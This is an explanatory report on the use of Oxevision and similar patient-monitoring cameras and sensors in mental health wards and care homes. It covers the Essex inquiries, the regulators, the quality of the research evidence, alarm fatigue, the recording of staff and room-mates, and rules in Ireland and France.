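According to Stop Oxevision's summary of the board minutes, EPUT carried out a rapid review after the ombudsman's decision and identified two options: pausing the system or continuing with immediate controls. The trust kept the system but changed its policy, so the camera now stays off unless the patient gives informed consent. It has also commissioned a wider review of the technology.

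The trust had previously promised less than this. In October 2025, Trent told the inquiry that staff were now actively seeking consent, but the cameras were off by default only after the decision on Miss B some months later. The difference matters most for patients too unwell to reply, because a camera that is on by default films them while staff wait for an answer.

Pausing the system would have immediately ended filming without consent, including filming caused by staff who had not yet learned the new rules. It would also have taken the system away from patients who wanted it. That makes opt-in defensible if the system benefits the patients who accept it and staff follow the policy. The "limited assurance" finding is a reason to doubt that staff are following the policy until someone has checked the wards again.

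Poor wording can also weaken such policies. The Lampard Inquiry's *Oxevision Comparator Trust Evidence Paper* (2026) reports that North East London NHS Foundation Trust now also requires opt-in consent, with the camera off by default. But the trust's procedure tells staff to turn the system on only "in response to identified and or with consent". A word is missing after "identified", probably "risk" or "need", and the "and or" could let a nurse conclude that an identified risk is enough without consent. The trust also keeps the cameras on in seclusion rooms and in its place of safety, where police bring people in crisis for assessment. RDaSH makes a similar exception for seclusion. Patients in both kinds of room are there against their will and often at their most distressed.

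### The data regulator's investigation

Bindmans, acting for Stop Oxevision, asked the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the United Kingdom's data protection regulator, to investigate whether the system collects, processes and retains patients' data lawfully. *ICO watchdog opens inquiry into cameras in mental health patients’ bedrooms* (Weaver, 2026), published in the Guardian on 19 June, reported that the regulator had opened an inquiry. The Hits Radio report in October mentioned only the request, but this doesn't contradict the earlier news that the ICO had acted on it.

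The ICO's inquiry could affect more patients than the ombudsman's decision, because every trust with the cameras has the same data protection duties. The ICO can ask whether continuous filming is necessary when staff look at only a few seconds of it, how long each trust keeps video, and whether the impact assessments cover what staff do. It can also order an organisation to stop a particular kind of processing.

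### The Lampard Inquiry

Baroness Kate Lampard chairs the inquiry, which has the legal power to demand evidence. According to NSUN, it is investigating more than 2,000 deaths among Essex mental health patients from 2000 to 2023. Its list of issues includes the use of technology on wards. It can recommend changes but cannot order them.

Stop Oxevision first gave evidence to the Lampard Inquiry in May 2025. In October 2025 the inquiry heard from Cozens and the campaigners, and then from Trent, who gave evidence after two videos about privacy and the technology's effect on patients' recovery (Lampard Inquiry, *Transcript of Hearing 14 October 2025*, 2025). The trust, EPUT, apologised after disclosing "very substantial changes" to its use of Oxevision less than three working days before a hearing on the subject, according to the BBC's *Inquiry 'extremely dissatisfied' with health trust*.

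On 8 December 2025, lawyers for Stop Oxevision asked the inquiry's chair for an interim recommendation that EPUT safely stop using Oxevision in all patients' bedrooms within three months. Lawyers for several groups of bereaved families supported the request. One of the families' law firms, Hodge Jones & Allen, had also proposed a recommendation on the urgent need for consent, which would have let the cameras stay for patients who agreed to them.

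The chair of the Lampard Inquiry replied on 26 January 2026 in *Chair’s Response to Submissions Made on 8 December 2025*. She recognised the strength of feeling but said she had to balance urgency against the need for any recommendation to have "a firm evidential basis". She had asked EPUT, LIO and others for more evidence, and would consider the question after a hearing on observations and technology. That hearing was in July because she had cancelled the one planned for April, partly to give her team time to investigate and partly for her own medical reasons. She also said that late material from EPUT and others had slowed the inquiry's work.

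The July hearings lasted three weeks. For comparison with Essex, the Lampard Inquiry called witnesses from Tees, Esk and Wear Valleys and from Leicestershire, who described how their trusts used the system (transcript, 21 July). It also heard from EPUT ward staff, bereaved relatives and a consultant mental health nurse. On 23 July, two University of Oxford statisticians, Christl Donnelly and Maria Christodoulou, gave evidence on the strength of the research behind Oxevision.

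The chair had already postponed the decision again. On the opening day, the Lampard Inquiry (2026) heard that it would return to the topic in October and that she would then consider the evidence from both hearings. EPUT's executives were also due to answer questions in October rather than July. Patient Safety Learning's *Early Lampard findings could come within weeks* (2026) reported that her test for acting early was whether she had identified issues that "might pose an urgent risk to patient safety".

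By then campaigners had increased their demands. On 20 October, lawyers for bereaved families urged the inquiry's chair to recommend suspending the cameras in psychiatric wards across England, according to EconoTimes' *Families Urge Essex Deaths Inquiry to Recommend Oxevision Suspension* (2026). The next day, Stop Oxevision backed calls to remove the system in Essex and nationally. The chair appears to have made no interim recommendation by early December 2026. Woodward reports that nobody expects the final recommendations before 2028.

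The chair had good reason to be cautious. A national recommendation to switch off a safety system could lead to deaths if the system works, and the statisticians' evidence was what she had said she lacked. But hospitals could start filming on limited evidence, while patients who wanted them to stop had to wait for firm evidence. The inquiry could have reduced that imbalance by dealing with consent first, as Hodge Jones & Allen had proposed, because the case for asking patients does not depend on how well the cameras work.

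### Who was responsible for what

Seven bodies had some responsibility for Oxevision, and an eighth regulates the device itself. None of them had the whole question in its remit.

| Body | Responsible for | Where its responsibility ended |
|---|---|---|
| LIO (formerly Oxehealth) | Designing the system and supporting the hospitals that use it | Ward staff, not the company, ask patients for consent |
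| Each NHS trust | Buying and configuring the system, the consent policy and patients' data | It judged its own need for the cameras |
| NHS England | National guidance to trusts | Its 2025 principles do not bind them |
| CQC | Inspecting the quality and safety of care | It does not approve equipment before a ward installs it |
| ICO | Enforcing data protection law | It does not judge whether the cameras work clinically |
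| Ombudsman | Complaints from individual patients | It needs a patient who is willing and able to complain |
| Lampard Inquiry | Investigating deaths in Essex and recommending changes | It cannot enforce its recommendations |
| Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency | The safety and performance of medical devices | It does not decide how a ward uses a device |

The trusts had the clearest duty. They controlled the data and could have asked patients from the start, and EPUT's change of policy shows that opt-in was possible without new legislation. But a trust that had bought the system and expected it to save staff time was badly placed to question it. Nobody outside the trust had to approve the decision, and the trust wrote its own impact assessment.

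Stop Oxevision's *Whose job is it anyway?* (2026) accuses the national bodies of passing responsibility to one another. The group says NHS England was first warned more than five and a half years before October 2026, which would be early 2021, before Miss B's admission. NHS England wrote to trusts about the technology in 2023 and published its principles in February 2025. It has since told all mental health trusts to review their use of visual monitoring, and insists that patients or families must consent.

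According to Stop Oxevision, evidence in October 2026 showed that NHS England followed up with trusts and referred ten of them to CQC after the campaigners' own review. The group responded with a mock invoice to NHS England for 40 months of work, including obtaining and reviewing documents and chasing trusts for answers. Former patients had done this work unpaid, although NHS England and CQC had far better access to the same information. NHS England could reply that trusts are legally responsible for their own wards and that it acted as concerns became clearer, but how it learned which trusts had a problem would be harder to defend.

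## Does the monitoring protect people, and what harm does it do?

An institution that cannot show that its monitoring works will struggle to justify it legally. Data protection law requires the monitoring to be necessary for care, and human rights law requires it to be proportionate. A bedroom camera that prevented no harm would meet neither requirement, even if the hospital kept the video perfectly secure.

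The law allows a hospital to act on reasonable evidence without waiting for a perfect trial. But the GDPR makes the controller responsible for showing that it complies, so if the evidence is inconclusive, patients do not have to prove that the camera is useless.

### The studies behind Oxevision

The consultancy SQW reviewed 68 documents and interviewed 11 people for CQC, which received the findings in March 2024 and published them in August 2025. SQW found limited evidence that cameras reduce self-harm, most of it from one study. That study reported relative reductions of 44% in bedroom self-harm and 48% in ligature incidents, a particularly dangerous form of self-harm. One trust also reported 26% less use of restraint on four psychiatric intensive care wards.

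The statisticians Donnelly and Christodoulou told the Lampard Inquiry that the 44% combines a fall in self-harm on wards with cameras and a rise over the same period on wards without them. The figure comes from Ndebele and colleagues (2024), who compared one male and one female ward with cameras, at Coventry and Warwickshire Partnership NHS Trust, with control wards that had none. Self-harm on the camera wards fell by 22%, but the fall was not statistically significant, and the margin of error was wide enough to include a rise.

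Suppose each group starts at a rate of 100. The camera wards drop to 78. For the ratio between the groups to come out at 0.56, which is a 44% reduction, the control wards must have risen to about 139:

78 ÷ 139 = 0.56

Much of the headline figure therefore comes from wards without cameras getting worse, and nobody has explained why they did. A control group is normally a strength because, if something had pushed up self-harm across the whole hospital, the cameras may have held it back. But with so few wards, the rise could be due to which patients happened to be there. Donnelly said that a 22% fall would impress her much more if many control wards had shown a rise.

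The result on ligature incidents is firmer. *The use and impact of surveillance-based technology initiatives*, a 2024 systematic review by Griffiths and colleagues, reports that these incidents fell significantly on the camera wards even without the comparison. The review rated all seven Oxevision studies it included as low quality, and all seven declared conflicts of interest.

Donnelly and Christodoulou reviewed three other studies of patient safety, by Ndebele and colleagues (2022), Wright and Singh (2022), and Kekic and colleagues (2026).

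| Study | Design | Reported result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ndebele and colleagues, 2022 | One male psychiatric intensive care ward, 31 patients, 12 months before and after | Fewer assaults and fewer emergency sedations after assaults | No control ward, and the drop in bedroom assaults was not significant |
| Wright and Singh, 2022 | Two dementia wards, 12 months before and 22 months after | Fewer night-time falls and emergency department visits | No control ward |
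| Kekic and colleagues, 2026 | Incident reports from six trusts, pooled | A "promising association" with fewer safety incidents | Combines small studies that may not be comparable |

A study that only compares outcomes before and after cameras are installed cannot separate their effect from that of other changes, such as new staff or a different mix of patients. Wards may also buy a safety system after an unusually bad year, and the next year is then likely to be better even if the system has no effect.

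Pooling studies does not remove such errors. Kekic and colleagues used a method that assumes the camera has the same true effect in every trust, and they did not formally test whether it does. If the effect varies between trusts, the method's margin of error is too narrow. A critique that Stop Oxevision lists among its papers argues that the meta-analysis shows no statistically significant association with four of its five measures of patient safety (self-harm, falls, assaults, restraint and emergency sedation). A non-significant result does not prove that the camera has no effect, because small studies can miss a real one, but a trust needs more than a possible benefit to justify filming every bedroom.

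A journal had published an earlier version of this meta-analysis in 2023 and then retracted it. Some of its authors worked for Oxehealth and had disclosed this in their affiliations but not in the conflicts of interest section. The peer reviewers saw the paper without names or affiliations, so they could not know about their employment. Kekic disagreed with the retraction on behalf of all the authors.

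Donnelly and Christodoulou found that about a third of the 45 papers they reviewed had a conflict of interest. They write that the evidence gives "only limited and cautious support" for Oxevision, with low to moderate support for the idea that it improves some safety outcomes. They knew of no randomised trial of it on mental health wards.

The company's barrister, Fiona Scolding, explained this by saying that manufacturers often fund clinical research, that mental health has fewer beds to study than physical health, and that a trial that withholds a useful treatment from half the patients is unethical. The last argument assumes that the treatment is already known to be useful, which is what a trial would test. Donnelly said that researchers could randomise patients or rooms, though consent would need careful thought. They could also randomise the order in which wards get the system, so that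 every ward eventually has it. Leicestershire's mental health trust piloted Oxevision and decided against it because the trust found the evidence lacking and already had other technology that did part of the job.

### Savings that depend on less time with patients

Hospitals also buy monitoring to save money, and the main published case for this is *Economic evaluation of a vision-based patient monitoring and management system* (2022) by Malcolm and colleagues. Oxehealth paid the consultancy where three of the five authors worked to build the model and write the paper. The model is a calculator that compares a year's costs with and without the cameras, using before-and-after data from the same Coventry and Warwickshire trust. It estimates these savings for an average ward of 16 beds:

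| | Acute adult ward | Dementia ward |
|---|---|---|
| Saving per patient | £272 | £4,591 |
| Saving per ward per year | £29,827 | £294,501 |
| Assumed cut in one-to-one observation | 20% | 71% |
| Cut needed to save cash within the year | 33% | 52% |

One-to-one observation is expensive because a member of staff stays with a single patient. The estimated 20% cut in this observation on acute wards was very uncertain, and the true figure could have been anywhere from a 36% cut to a 13% increase. When Malcolm and colleagues left one-to-one observation out of their model, it no longer showed a saving. A 20% cut would have freed up staff time, but the trust needed a 33% cut for its lower spending on extra staff to cover the cost of the system.

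The dementia figures have a worse problem, although they look stronger. The largest saving in the model depends on the 71% cut, which Malcolm and colleagues treated as statistically significant. Oxehealth's own summary, *Oxevision Evidence*, notes that nobody could calculate a significance level for it because the records did not identify patients. Wright and Singh, who reported the cut, did not analyse it further because a policy had changed while they were collecting data.

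A busy manager could easily miss all this, because the paper's abstract says the system is "likely to be cost saving within both settings examined" and does not mention that the acute ward saving disappeared in the paper's own check. Donnelly told the inquiry that she would expect most NHS managers to have little statistical training and to rely on summaries. A companion study of psychiatric intensive care had the same weakness: its estimated saving fell from about £72,000 per ward per year to £1,140 without one-to-one observation. On 15 July 2026, a journal retracted another cost study, by Buckley and colleagues, partly because they had not had access to all the clinical data behind their model. The company had shared in the decision to publish that study.

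The savings are also hard to reconcile with how trusts and the company describe the system. Witnesses repeatedly told the Lampard Inquiry that it should not replace one-to-one observation, yet most of the modelled saving comes from doing less of it. The company could plausibly argue that staff who know more about a patient's nights can safely end one-to-one observation sooner, but testing this would mean checking what happened to those patients afterwards, including whether they lost helpful time with staff.

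### Why a count of incidents cannot show harm prevented

The company says its system supported staff in 1,774 incidents, but this count doesn't measure harm prevented, because it doesn't account for what would have happened without the alerts. In some incidents, a nurse may have been about to look in anyway, or the patient may have called for help. In others, the patient may not have been in danger.

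A ward with cameras might record 100 such incidents and 10 serious injuries in a year. If a similar ward without cameras also has 10 serious injuries, the cameras prevented none. If it has 30, they may have prevented 20. The incident count is 100 in both cases, so it doesn't measure how many injuries the cameras prevented. It also leaves out emergencies that the software missed and any in which staff stayed away because they trusted the software.

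The same caution applies to the campaigners' evidence. A death on a monitored ward does not show that the monitoring caused it, since monitored patients include those at the highest risk. But deaths can reveal how the protection failed, and the accounts from Essex suggest that it failed after the alert.

### Muted alerts and missed visits

Elise Sebastian died after staff found her unresponsive in her room. Nina Ali, a lawyer for her family, told Hits Radio that staff had muted the alerts and left Sebastian alone for nearly 30 minutes. Ali said that in case after case, staff had ignored, misunderstood or muted alerts, or relied on the system by default.

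Sophie Alderman, 27, killed herself in a hospital in Rochford, Essex, in August 2022 while Oxevision was monitoring her. Her illness had made her afraid of being spied on. Her mother, Tammy Smith, told the inquiry that the camera contributed to her daughter's paranoia, and says that its alert function failed when it was most needed.

Evidence from staff suggests these were not isolated lapses. Dawn Low, who worked on an Essex ward, told the Lampard Inquiry that the noise from the system was constant and that she thought colleagues were "just carrying on and ignoring it". Beverly Switzer, a healthcare assistant who used the system for observations she was required to do, said her only training was another assistant showing her how it worked. Another witness described a practical reason for shortcuts, saying it was sometimes impossible to check every patient as often as their care plans required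 in the time allowed.

An alert protects someone only if several things go right in turn. Suppose the software detects 90% of emergencies, staff notice 70% of its alerts, and they reach the patient in time in 70% of those cases:

0.9 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.44

The ward then reaches fewer than half of its emergencies in time, even though the software performs well. If staff also make fewer rounds because they trust the alerts, patients could be worse off than without the system. Making sure someone answers the alerts would help more than buying better software.

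Jill Archibald, an expert witness and consultant mental health nurse, said that in her experience a ward has to assign someone to carry the device and respond to it, so the system added work and did not save time. She valued the view it gave staff into bedrooms when nobody was there. But she saw no direct link between the system and better care in any of the cases she reviewed, and recommended national standards for the minimum response to an alert. Another witness, Zoe Bunting, saw only one clear benefit, that the system made it harder to fill in observation records after the event.

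Donnelly and Christodoulou found that the camera's readings can match manual readings by staff if the patient keeps still, but the studies covered a limited range of skin tones, and tattoos can interfere. The validation studies on mental health wards did not report patients' skin colour, so a trust cannot tell from them whether the camera works equally well for all its patients.

### Do bed alarms and fall sensors prevent falls?

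Researchers have tested bed alarms, but not Oxevision, in randomised trials, and the results were disappointing. Shorr and colleagues (2012) randomised 16 nursing units in an American hospital, which treated 27,672 patients. Half the units received training and support to use bed alarms more, and used them on about 64 days per 1,000 patient-days, against fewer than 2 on the other units. Falls did not decrease. The ratio between the two groups was 1.09 (confidence interval 0.85 to 1.53), and injuries and the use of physical restraints did not differ.

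A British trial by Sahota and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned 1,839 older patients to normal care or to bed and chair pressure sensors linked to staff pagers. Patients with sensors had 8.71 bedside falls per 1,000 bed-days, compared with 9.84 for the others, a difference of about a tenth that could easily be due to chance.

One explanation is that a bed alarm sounds when the patient is already getting up, and a confused, unsteady patient may fall within seconds. Unless a nurse is close by and free, help comes too late to prevent the fall. The alarm can still shorten the time the patient spends on the floor, but a trial that counts only falls will not measure this benefit.

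Newer systems aim for an earlier or more accurate warning. On the two dementia wards that Wright and Singh studied, Oxehealth had fitted cameras in half the bedrooms. The company reports a statistically significant 68% reduction in transfers to emergency departments. It also reports 82% fewer moderately severe falls in bedrooms at night, but that figure is based on a drop from seven falls to one. These results are encouraging, but the study design cannot rule out other causes. This matters because bed alarms also seemed obviously useful until trials compared them with normal care.

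A system can detect falls without preventing them. The depth camera that Kamo and colleagues tested in a Japanese care home detected more falls than staff reported, but there was no evidence that residents fell less often. The benefit of wearable vital-sign monitors on general hospital wards is also uncertain. In pooled studies, patients who wore them died less often, but the margin of error was wide enough to include no benefit.

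Alarms can also restrict people. Under American federal guidance to nursing home inspectors, a position-change alarm is a restraint if the resident is afraid to move in case it goes off. A frail person who stops moving loses strength, which makes falls more likely.

### Why most alarms can be false even when the detector is good

A fall detector's sensitivity is the share of real falls that set off the alarm, and its specificity is the share of periods without a fall in which no alarm sounds. Even a detector with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity would produce mostly false alarms, because falls are so rare.

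A hypothetical ward of 25 older patients has 1,000 patient-days, or 24,000 patient-hours, over 40 days. In this example, 10 falls occur in that time, close to the rate in the British trial, and each occurs in a different hour.

- The detector catches 90% of the 10 falls, which gives 9 true alarms.
- It goes off wrongly in 1% of the other 23,990 hours, which gives about 240 false alarms.
- The share of alarms that are real is 9 ÷ (9 + 240), or about 3.6%.

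Staff would answer about 27 false alarms for every real fall. The ward would hear only about six alarms a day, so answering them would not take long. The harm is that staff learn that the alarm almost never means a fall, and start finishing what they are doing before they respond. This is called alarm fatigue, and it is a reasonable response when 96% of the alarms are false. Alarms from other equipment on the ward add to it.

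For half the alarms to be real, specificity would have to rise to about 99.96%. A manufacturer can get closer to this by making the detector less sensitive, but it then misses more falls. The Japanese depth camera missed nearly half the falls, and more than half its alarms were still false. No setting removes this trade-off, which gets worse as events become rarer, and life-threatening emergencies are much rarer than falls.

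If a hospital monitored only patients who fall ten times as often as the average, the same detector would produce about one real alarm for every three false ones. Monitoring everyone intrudes on more people and makes each alarm less likely to be real, which gives a ward a practical reason to use sensors selectively.

### How patients and staff experience it

The best argument for sensors at night is that they can protect patients' sleep. *A service evaluation of passive remote monitoring technology for patients*, a study of staff and patients in one high-secure psychiatric hospital, says staff on such wards check most patients through the bedroom door window every 15 to 30 minutes. It notes that checking vital signs in person can cause insomnia, which researchers have linked to agitation, aggression and suicidal behaviour. Night checks can therefore add to the risk they are meant to control.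 Oxehealth's *Vision-based patient monitoring and management in mental health settings* says an Oxford trust introduced cameras on an acute ward partly so that staff could observe patients without disturbing their sleep.

Some patients prefer the camera. Malcolm and colleagues cite research in which patients said they felt safer, slept better and had more privacy with fewer staff coming into their room. They also cite surveys and interviews on 22 wards in eight trusts, according to which the system made observation less intrusive. Chloe Cawston, who gave evidence to the Lampard Inquiry as a member of staff in Essex, thought the system useful for monitoring physical health and sleep.

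Some patients find the monitoring frightening. In *A response to "Surveillance is not safety"*, Dewa, Hafferty and colleagues (2026) reply to two critics of their high-secure hospital study and confirm that they reported patients' paranoia and anxiety. CQC's review found that cameras could worsen patients' symptoms and cause longer-term trauma. Some of the patients' accounts it drew on suggested that the technology could increase the risk of self-harm or change the form it takes. A camera in the bedroom may move self-harm to a place without one, and a study that counts only bedroom incidents would record that as a success.

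*Patients Warn That Mental Health Surveillance Could Undermine Care* (Sears, 2026) reports on research in which both patients and nurses feared that video monitoring could damage trust between them and replace human care. The research recorded fears rather than measured harm, and the reported improvements in sleep and safety also rest mostly on what people said when asked. But trust matters on a psychiatric ward because patients who trust a nurse are more likely to say when they feel suicidal, which a camera cannot detect.

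Donnelly told the Lampard Inquiry that patients may benefit from not being woken, but that those who go longer without seeing anyone may feel that staff are not monitoring them properly. Few of the studies she reviewed had asked patients which of these they had experienced.

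## What may be sensed where staff, visitors and room-mates are recorded too?

Hospitals and care homes justify a bedroom sensor by its benefit to one patient or resident, but it also records the nurse who washes them, visiting relatives and any room-mate. None of these people needs the monitoring, and the provider's legal grounds for monitoring the patient do not automatically extend to them.

### Ambient intelligence on hospital wards

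Ambient intelligence combines contactless sensors, such as depth or infrared cameras, with software that interprets what people in a space are doing. Hospitals were an early place to try it, and many of the first projects measured the work of staff.

Hand hygiene is the standard example. Hospitals usually send someone to watch, but observers see only a small sample, and staff who notice them tend to clean their hands more often. In *Towards Vision-Based Smart Hospitals*, Haque and colleagues (2017) used depth sensors instead. Their software follows each person from one sensor to the next and checks whether they used a gel dispenser when they entered or left a patient's room. It outperformed both hidden human observers and badges that register when someone is near a dispenser, but it has to track everyone on the corridor, including visitors.

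Yeung and colleagues (2019) used depth sensors in an intensive care unit to record when patients got in and out of bed or a chair, because early movement helps recovery. The software recognised these events with an average sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 89%. It also counted the staff who helped, and the count was right 69% of the time. A hospital could use that count to plan staffing, or to ask why a nurse moved a patient alone.

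Two early analyses set out the legal and ethical questions. *Ethical and Legal Aspects of Ambient Intelligence in Hospitals* (Gerke, Yeung and Cohen, 2020) discusses privacy and legal liability, among other things. *Ethical issues in using ambient intelligence in health-care settings* (Martinez-Martin and colleagues, 2021) concentrates on privacy, data management, bias and informed consent. Both groups included people who build these systems, such as Yeung, which gives them technical knowledge and also an interest in wards accepting the technology.

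If a patient falls while a nurse is helping them, a recording may show that the nurse did everything right, which helps the nurse's defence, or left too soon, which supports the patient's claim. In an American malpractice case, the patient's lawyers can generally demand relevant recordings. A hospital that deletes its data within minutes protects everyone's privacy but also destroys evidence an injured patient might need. Hospitals should therefore set a retention period before any incident, so that people have less reason to suspect them of deleting recordings to protect themselves.

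Depth images hide faces, but they do little to keep staff anonymous, because the rota shows who was on duty and there may be only one nurse on the ward at night. Staff also can't easily refuse the sensors, because the hospital asking them to accept is their employer.

### AI cameras and virtual nursing

Some American hospitals now put a camera, microphone and screen in ordinary patient rooms. A "virtual nurse" in a remote centre uses them to ask admission questions, explain discharge instructions or watch a patient who might fall. Software can analyse the same video continuously, which lets one person oversee many rooms.

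*Continuous patient monitoring with AI* (Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, made by the company LookDeep Health. The study drew on over 1,000 days of monitoring of more than 300 patients at high risk of falling, in 11 partner hospitals. The software locates the people and furniture in the room and identifies which person is the patient (F1 score 0.98). It also estimates when the patient is alone, since falls often happen then. But a patient who is alone has no staff with them, so a manager could use the same data to measure either fall risk or how much attention the nurses gave.

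In a survey of 880 nurses working on American wards with virtual nursing, 57% said it did not reduce their workload, although 53% thought it improved the quality of care (Muir et al., 2024). If a hospital installs cameras for virtual nursing to reduce nurses' workload, and the nurses don't feel that it does, the hospital has a weaker argument for recording them.

In a shared room, a patient who answers a remote nurse's admission questions aloud reveals their medical history to the person in the next bed. HIPAA allows this kind of incidental disclosure if the hospital takes reasonable precautions. The microphone also picks up the neighbour, who may be talking to their own doctor behind a curtain. A hospital can reduce both problems by keeping the microphone off between calls and giving patients headphones, but a patient who cannot see whether the microphone is on has to trust the hospital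 to turn it off.

### When care data become a record of staff performance

A fall detector can produce a record of staff members' work without identifying them. Suppose a radar unit in a care home sends an alert at 03:12:10 and detects a second person entering the room at 03:19:05, a response time of 6 minutes and 55 seconds. If only one care worker was on duty, that figure is the worker's personal data under the GDPR, even though the system never stored their name. After a month, the home could calculate an average response time for each worker on the night rota.

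Alarm response times would be a poor measure of anyone's work. Care workers who look after the frailest residents get more alarms, and a worker may respond slowly because they are holding another resident upright in the shower. If nearly all of a detector's alarms are false, finishing the shower may be the right decision. A worker who knows that the home times their responses may leave the shower too early.

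The GDPR's rule on purpose limitation restricts this reuse. In its guidelines on video devices, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2019), which brings together the EU's national regulators, warns that people may accept video surveillance for a specific security purpose, and that operators must then prevent its misuse for purposes such as tracking employees' performance. Employers also have to be open about cameras. Under general guidance from Ireland's regulator, the Data Protection Commission (2023), they should bring any camera policy that covers a workplace to employees' attention.

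Continuous monitoring of staff is hard to justify even with notice. *Délibération n°2010-112* (2010), a decision by the French data protection regulator CNIL, concerned a company that kept its employees under constant camera surveillance, including in the staff rest room. The company promised that the rest room camera would soon stop recording and that only the local guard post would see its live images, but CNIL still ruled against it. The company was not a care provider. A care home can argue that its sensors are there for the residents, which is a much better reason than supervising staff, but the effect on someone who works in those rooms for a whole shift is similar.

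When employees challenge workplace monitoring, the European Court of Human Rights considers whether the employer gave notice, how far the monitoring went, what reason the employer had and whether something less intrusive would have worked. In *López Ribalda* (2019), it accepted a Spanish supermarket's use of hidden cameras to film cashiers for ten days because the manager reasonably suspected serious theft, but it said a slight suspicion would not be enough. A hospital that suspects someone of stealing morphine could rely on that reasoning for a short, targeted investigation, but not for permanently scoring every nurse.

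The EU's AI Act will add to these limits. Annex III classes AI as high-risk if it is intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour, or to allocate tasks based on their behaviour. Employers who use high-risk systems at work must tell the affected workers and their representatives beforehand. These rules apply from December 2027, while the ban on inferring employees' emotions is already in force. The entry on workers would not normally cover a fall detector. It could if the maker added a dashboard that ranks care workers by response time, or if a care home used the detector's AI to rank them that way.

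National employment law may also give staff a say. In Germany, a works council elected by employees has a right of co-determination over technical devices that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance, and the courts apply this whether or not the employer intends to monitor them. Before a private German hospital installs the sensors, its council could therefore insist on an agreement that limits the use of response times. American law is weaker. No general federal law stops an employer from filming employees at work, although the National Labor Relations Board held in 1997 that a unionised employer must bargain with the union over hidden cameras.

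Patients have good reason to want some of these records kept. In Essex, lawyers for bereaved families alleged that staff muted alerts and left patients alone, and system logs could help establish whether they did. Banning all use of sensor data against staff would protect careless employees and harm patients' interests. Providers can investigate a specific serious incident without routinely scoring everyone. Ireland's public health service, the HSE, requires a written request for CCTV footage in an internal investigation, approved by someone at general manager level or above. The same rule would suit radar logs, provided managers have no everyday access to them.

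### Room-mates and visitors

European providers usually justify monitoring a resident by the need to provide care. That justification covers a resident who is likely to fall, but not a room-mate who isn't. If a ceiling radar unit covers two beds, it may record the breathing and night-time movements of both residents. The home needs a separate justification for monitoring the second resident, and if the radar cannot tell the beds apart, that is a reason to choose another sensor.

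The room-mate's rights are also hard to put into practice. A room-mate may have a right to object, but a home with one sensor for the room cannot stop monitoring only that person. Access requests cause a similar problem. Under the Data Protection Commission's *Guidance on the Use of CCTV in Residential Care Settings* (2026), a provider normally answers an access request with a copy of the video, but first has to consider whether releasing it would harm the other people in it. A home can blur a room-mate's face on video, but it may have no way to remove one person from a radar log of two people whose signals overlap.

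Equipment that measures one bed, such as a mattress strip, mostly avoids recording other people. Some radar units and depth cameras let the installer draw a zone, and the software ignores movement outside it. A zone is less protective than a strip, because the unit still receives signals from the whole room and someone can redraw the zone later.

Visitors are in a weaker position in one respect, because they have no care plan in which staff could record a refusal. The home can tell them about the sensor, but a husband who dislikes it can only stay away or meet his wife in the lounge. If the sensor estimates vital signs, it may collect his health data without a care purpose. The home could choose a system that stops estimating vital signs when it detects more than one person, or one that can be paused during visits. Pausing is usually safe because the visitor can call for help.

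According to guidance from the Department of Health in Victoria, Australia, mental health services need the consent of each party to a private activity before they monitor it, so one visitor's refusal is enough to prevent the monitoring. Under the same guidance, services should not use surveillance in bedrooms at all.

### Ireland's rules for care settings

The most recent rules are from Ireland, where the Data Protection Commission published guidance in August 2026 for mental health services, nursing homes and centres for disabled people. It worked with the Mental Health Commission, which regulates mental health services and wrote a code of practice on digital monitoring at the same time.

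The Data Protection Commission regards consent as generally the wrong legal basis for using cameras in residential care. Instead, the provider has to show that there is a real and specific problem that less intrusive measures, such as more staff, an alarm or training, cannot reasonably solve. A belief that cameras might be useful or reassuring is not enough. The threshold is "extremely high" in bedrooms and bathrooms. Providers should not use cameras as a substitute for staff, and they must stop filming immediately if the original reason disappears.

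The guidance deals with staff briefly. A provider whose cameras also film employees should consider whether its legal basis is appropriate for the relationship between employer and employee. The regulator thinks providers will almost always need an impact assessment, which may include consulting residents, their advocates, and staff or their representatives. The regulator's short passage on wearables and room sensors applies the same test of necessity.

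The Irish Data Protection Commission's guidance is doubtful where it states that live viewing without recording does not involve processing personal data, and so falls outside data protection law. The Commission's own glossary lists collecting and consulting data as forms of processing, and a digital camera collects and transmits images whether or not anyone saves them. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that the GDPR applies to teachers' data when schools stream their lessons live. Under the Commission's interpretation, a nursing home could show a resident's bedroom on a screen all night and the GDPR would not protect that resident, although the guidance does recommend training staff and limiting who can see the feed. Software that detects falls from a live feed would still process personal data, because it creates new information about the resident.

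Psychiatric units have a stricter rule. Irish Statute Book's *Mental Health Act 2001 (Approved Centres) Regulations 2006* (2006) sets conditions for any camera "or other such monitoring device" that staff use to observe residents:

- Only a health professional responsible for the resident may use it, and only for the resident's health and welfare.
- It must be clearly labelled and visible, and the unit must tell the resident or their representative about it.
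- It must be incapable of recording or storing the resident's image, or of sending it anywhere except the screen that this professional is watching.
- Staff must not use it if the resident starts to behave in a way that compromises their dignity.

A system that stores bedroom video, as those in English psychiatric wards have done, could not meet the third condition. The fourth is hard to apply, because staff have to look to discover that a resident is undressing or distressed. The rule about recording also fits cameras better than other sensors. A stored stick figure from a depth camera might count as an image of the resident, but a radar or Wi-Fi log probably would not, even though it may reveal just as much about the resident's night.

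The new code is meant to be broader. The Echo's *Cork TD says use of surveillance in mental health services raises serious concerns* lists infrared cameras, sensors, alarms, GPS trackers and body-worn cameras among the technologies discussed at the consultation stage. *Residential care services will have to declare where CCTV is being used* (Michael, 2026) reported that services would have to review all the technologies they already use. The code takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers the psychiatric units that the Mental Health Commission registers. Nursing homes and disability centres therefore have to rely on the general guidance, including its weak position on live viewing.

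### France, Sweden and suspicion of abuse

French regulators consulted the public on cameras in care-home bedrooms before deciding what to allow. ERENA's *Avis 2023/1* (2023), an opinion by a regional ethics body in south-west France, identified two apparent aims for the cameras, making residents safer and detecting abuse. According to CNIL's *Social* page for the welfare sector, care homes are generally not supposed to install cameras in residents' rooms. CNIL's 2024 recommendation accepted them only for detecting abuse, as an exception.

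A home can use the exception only if there are several consistent signs of abuse, such as unexplained bruises or a change in the resident's behaviour, and an internal investigation has failed to settle whether abuse took place or who was responsible. According to *La Cnil autorise la vidéosurveillance en cas de suspicion de mauvais traitements*, a report in the French doctors' newspaper Le Quotidien du Médecin, the home may film only for a limited period and must disconnect the camera when relatives visit, unless it suspects them. It should also seek the resident's consent.

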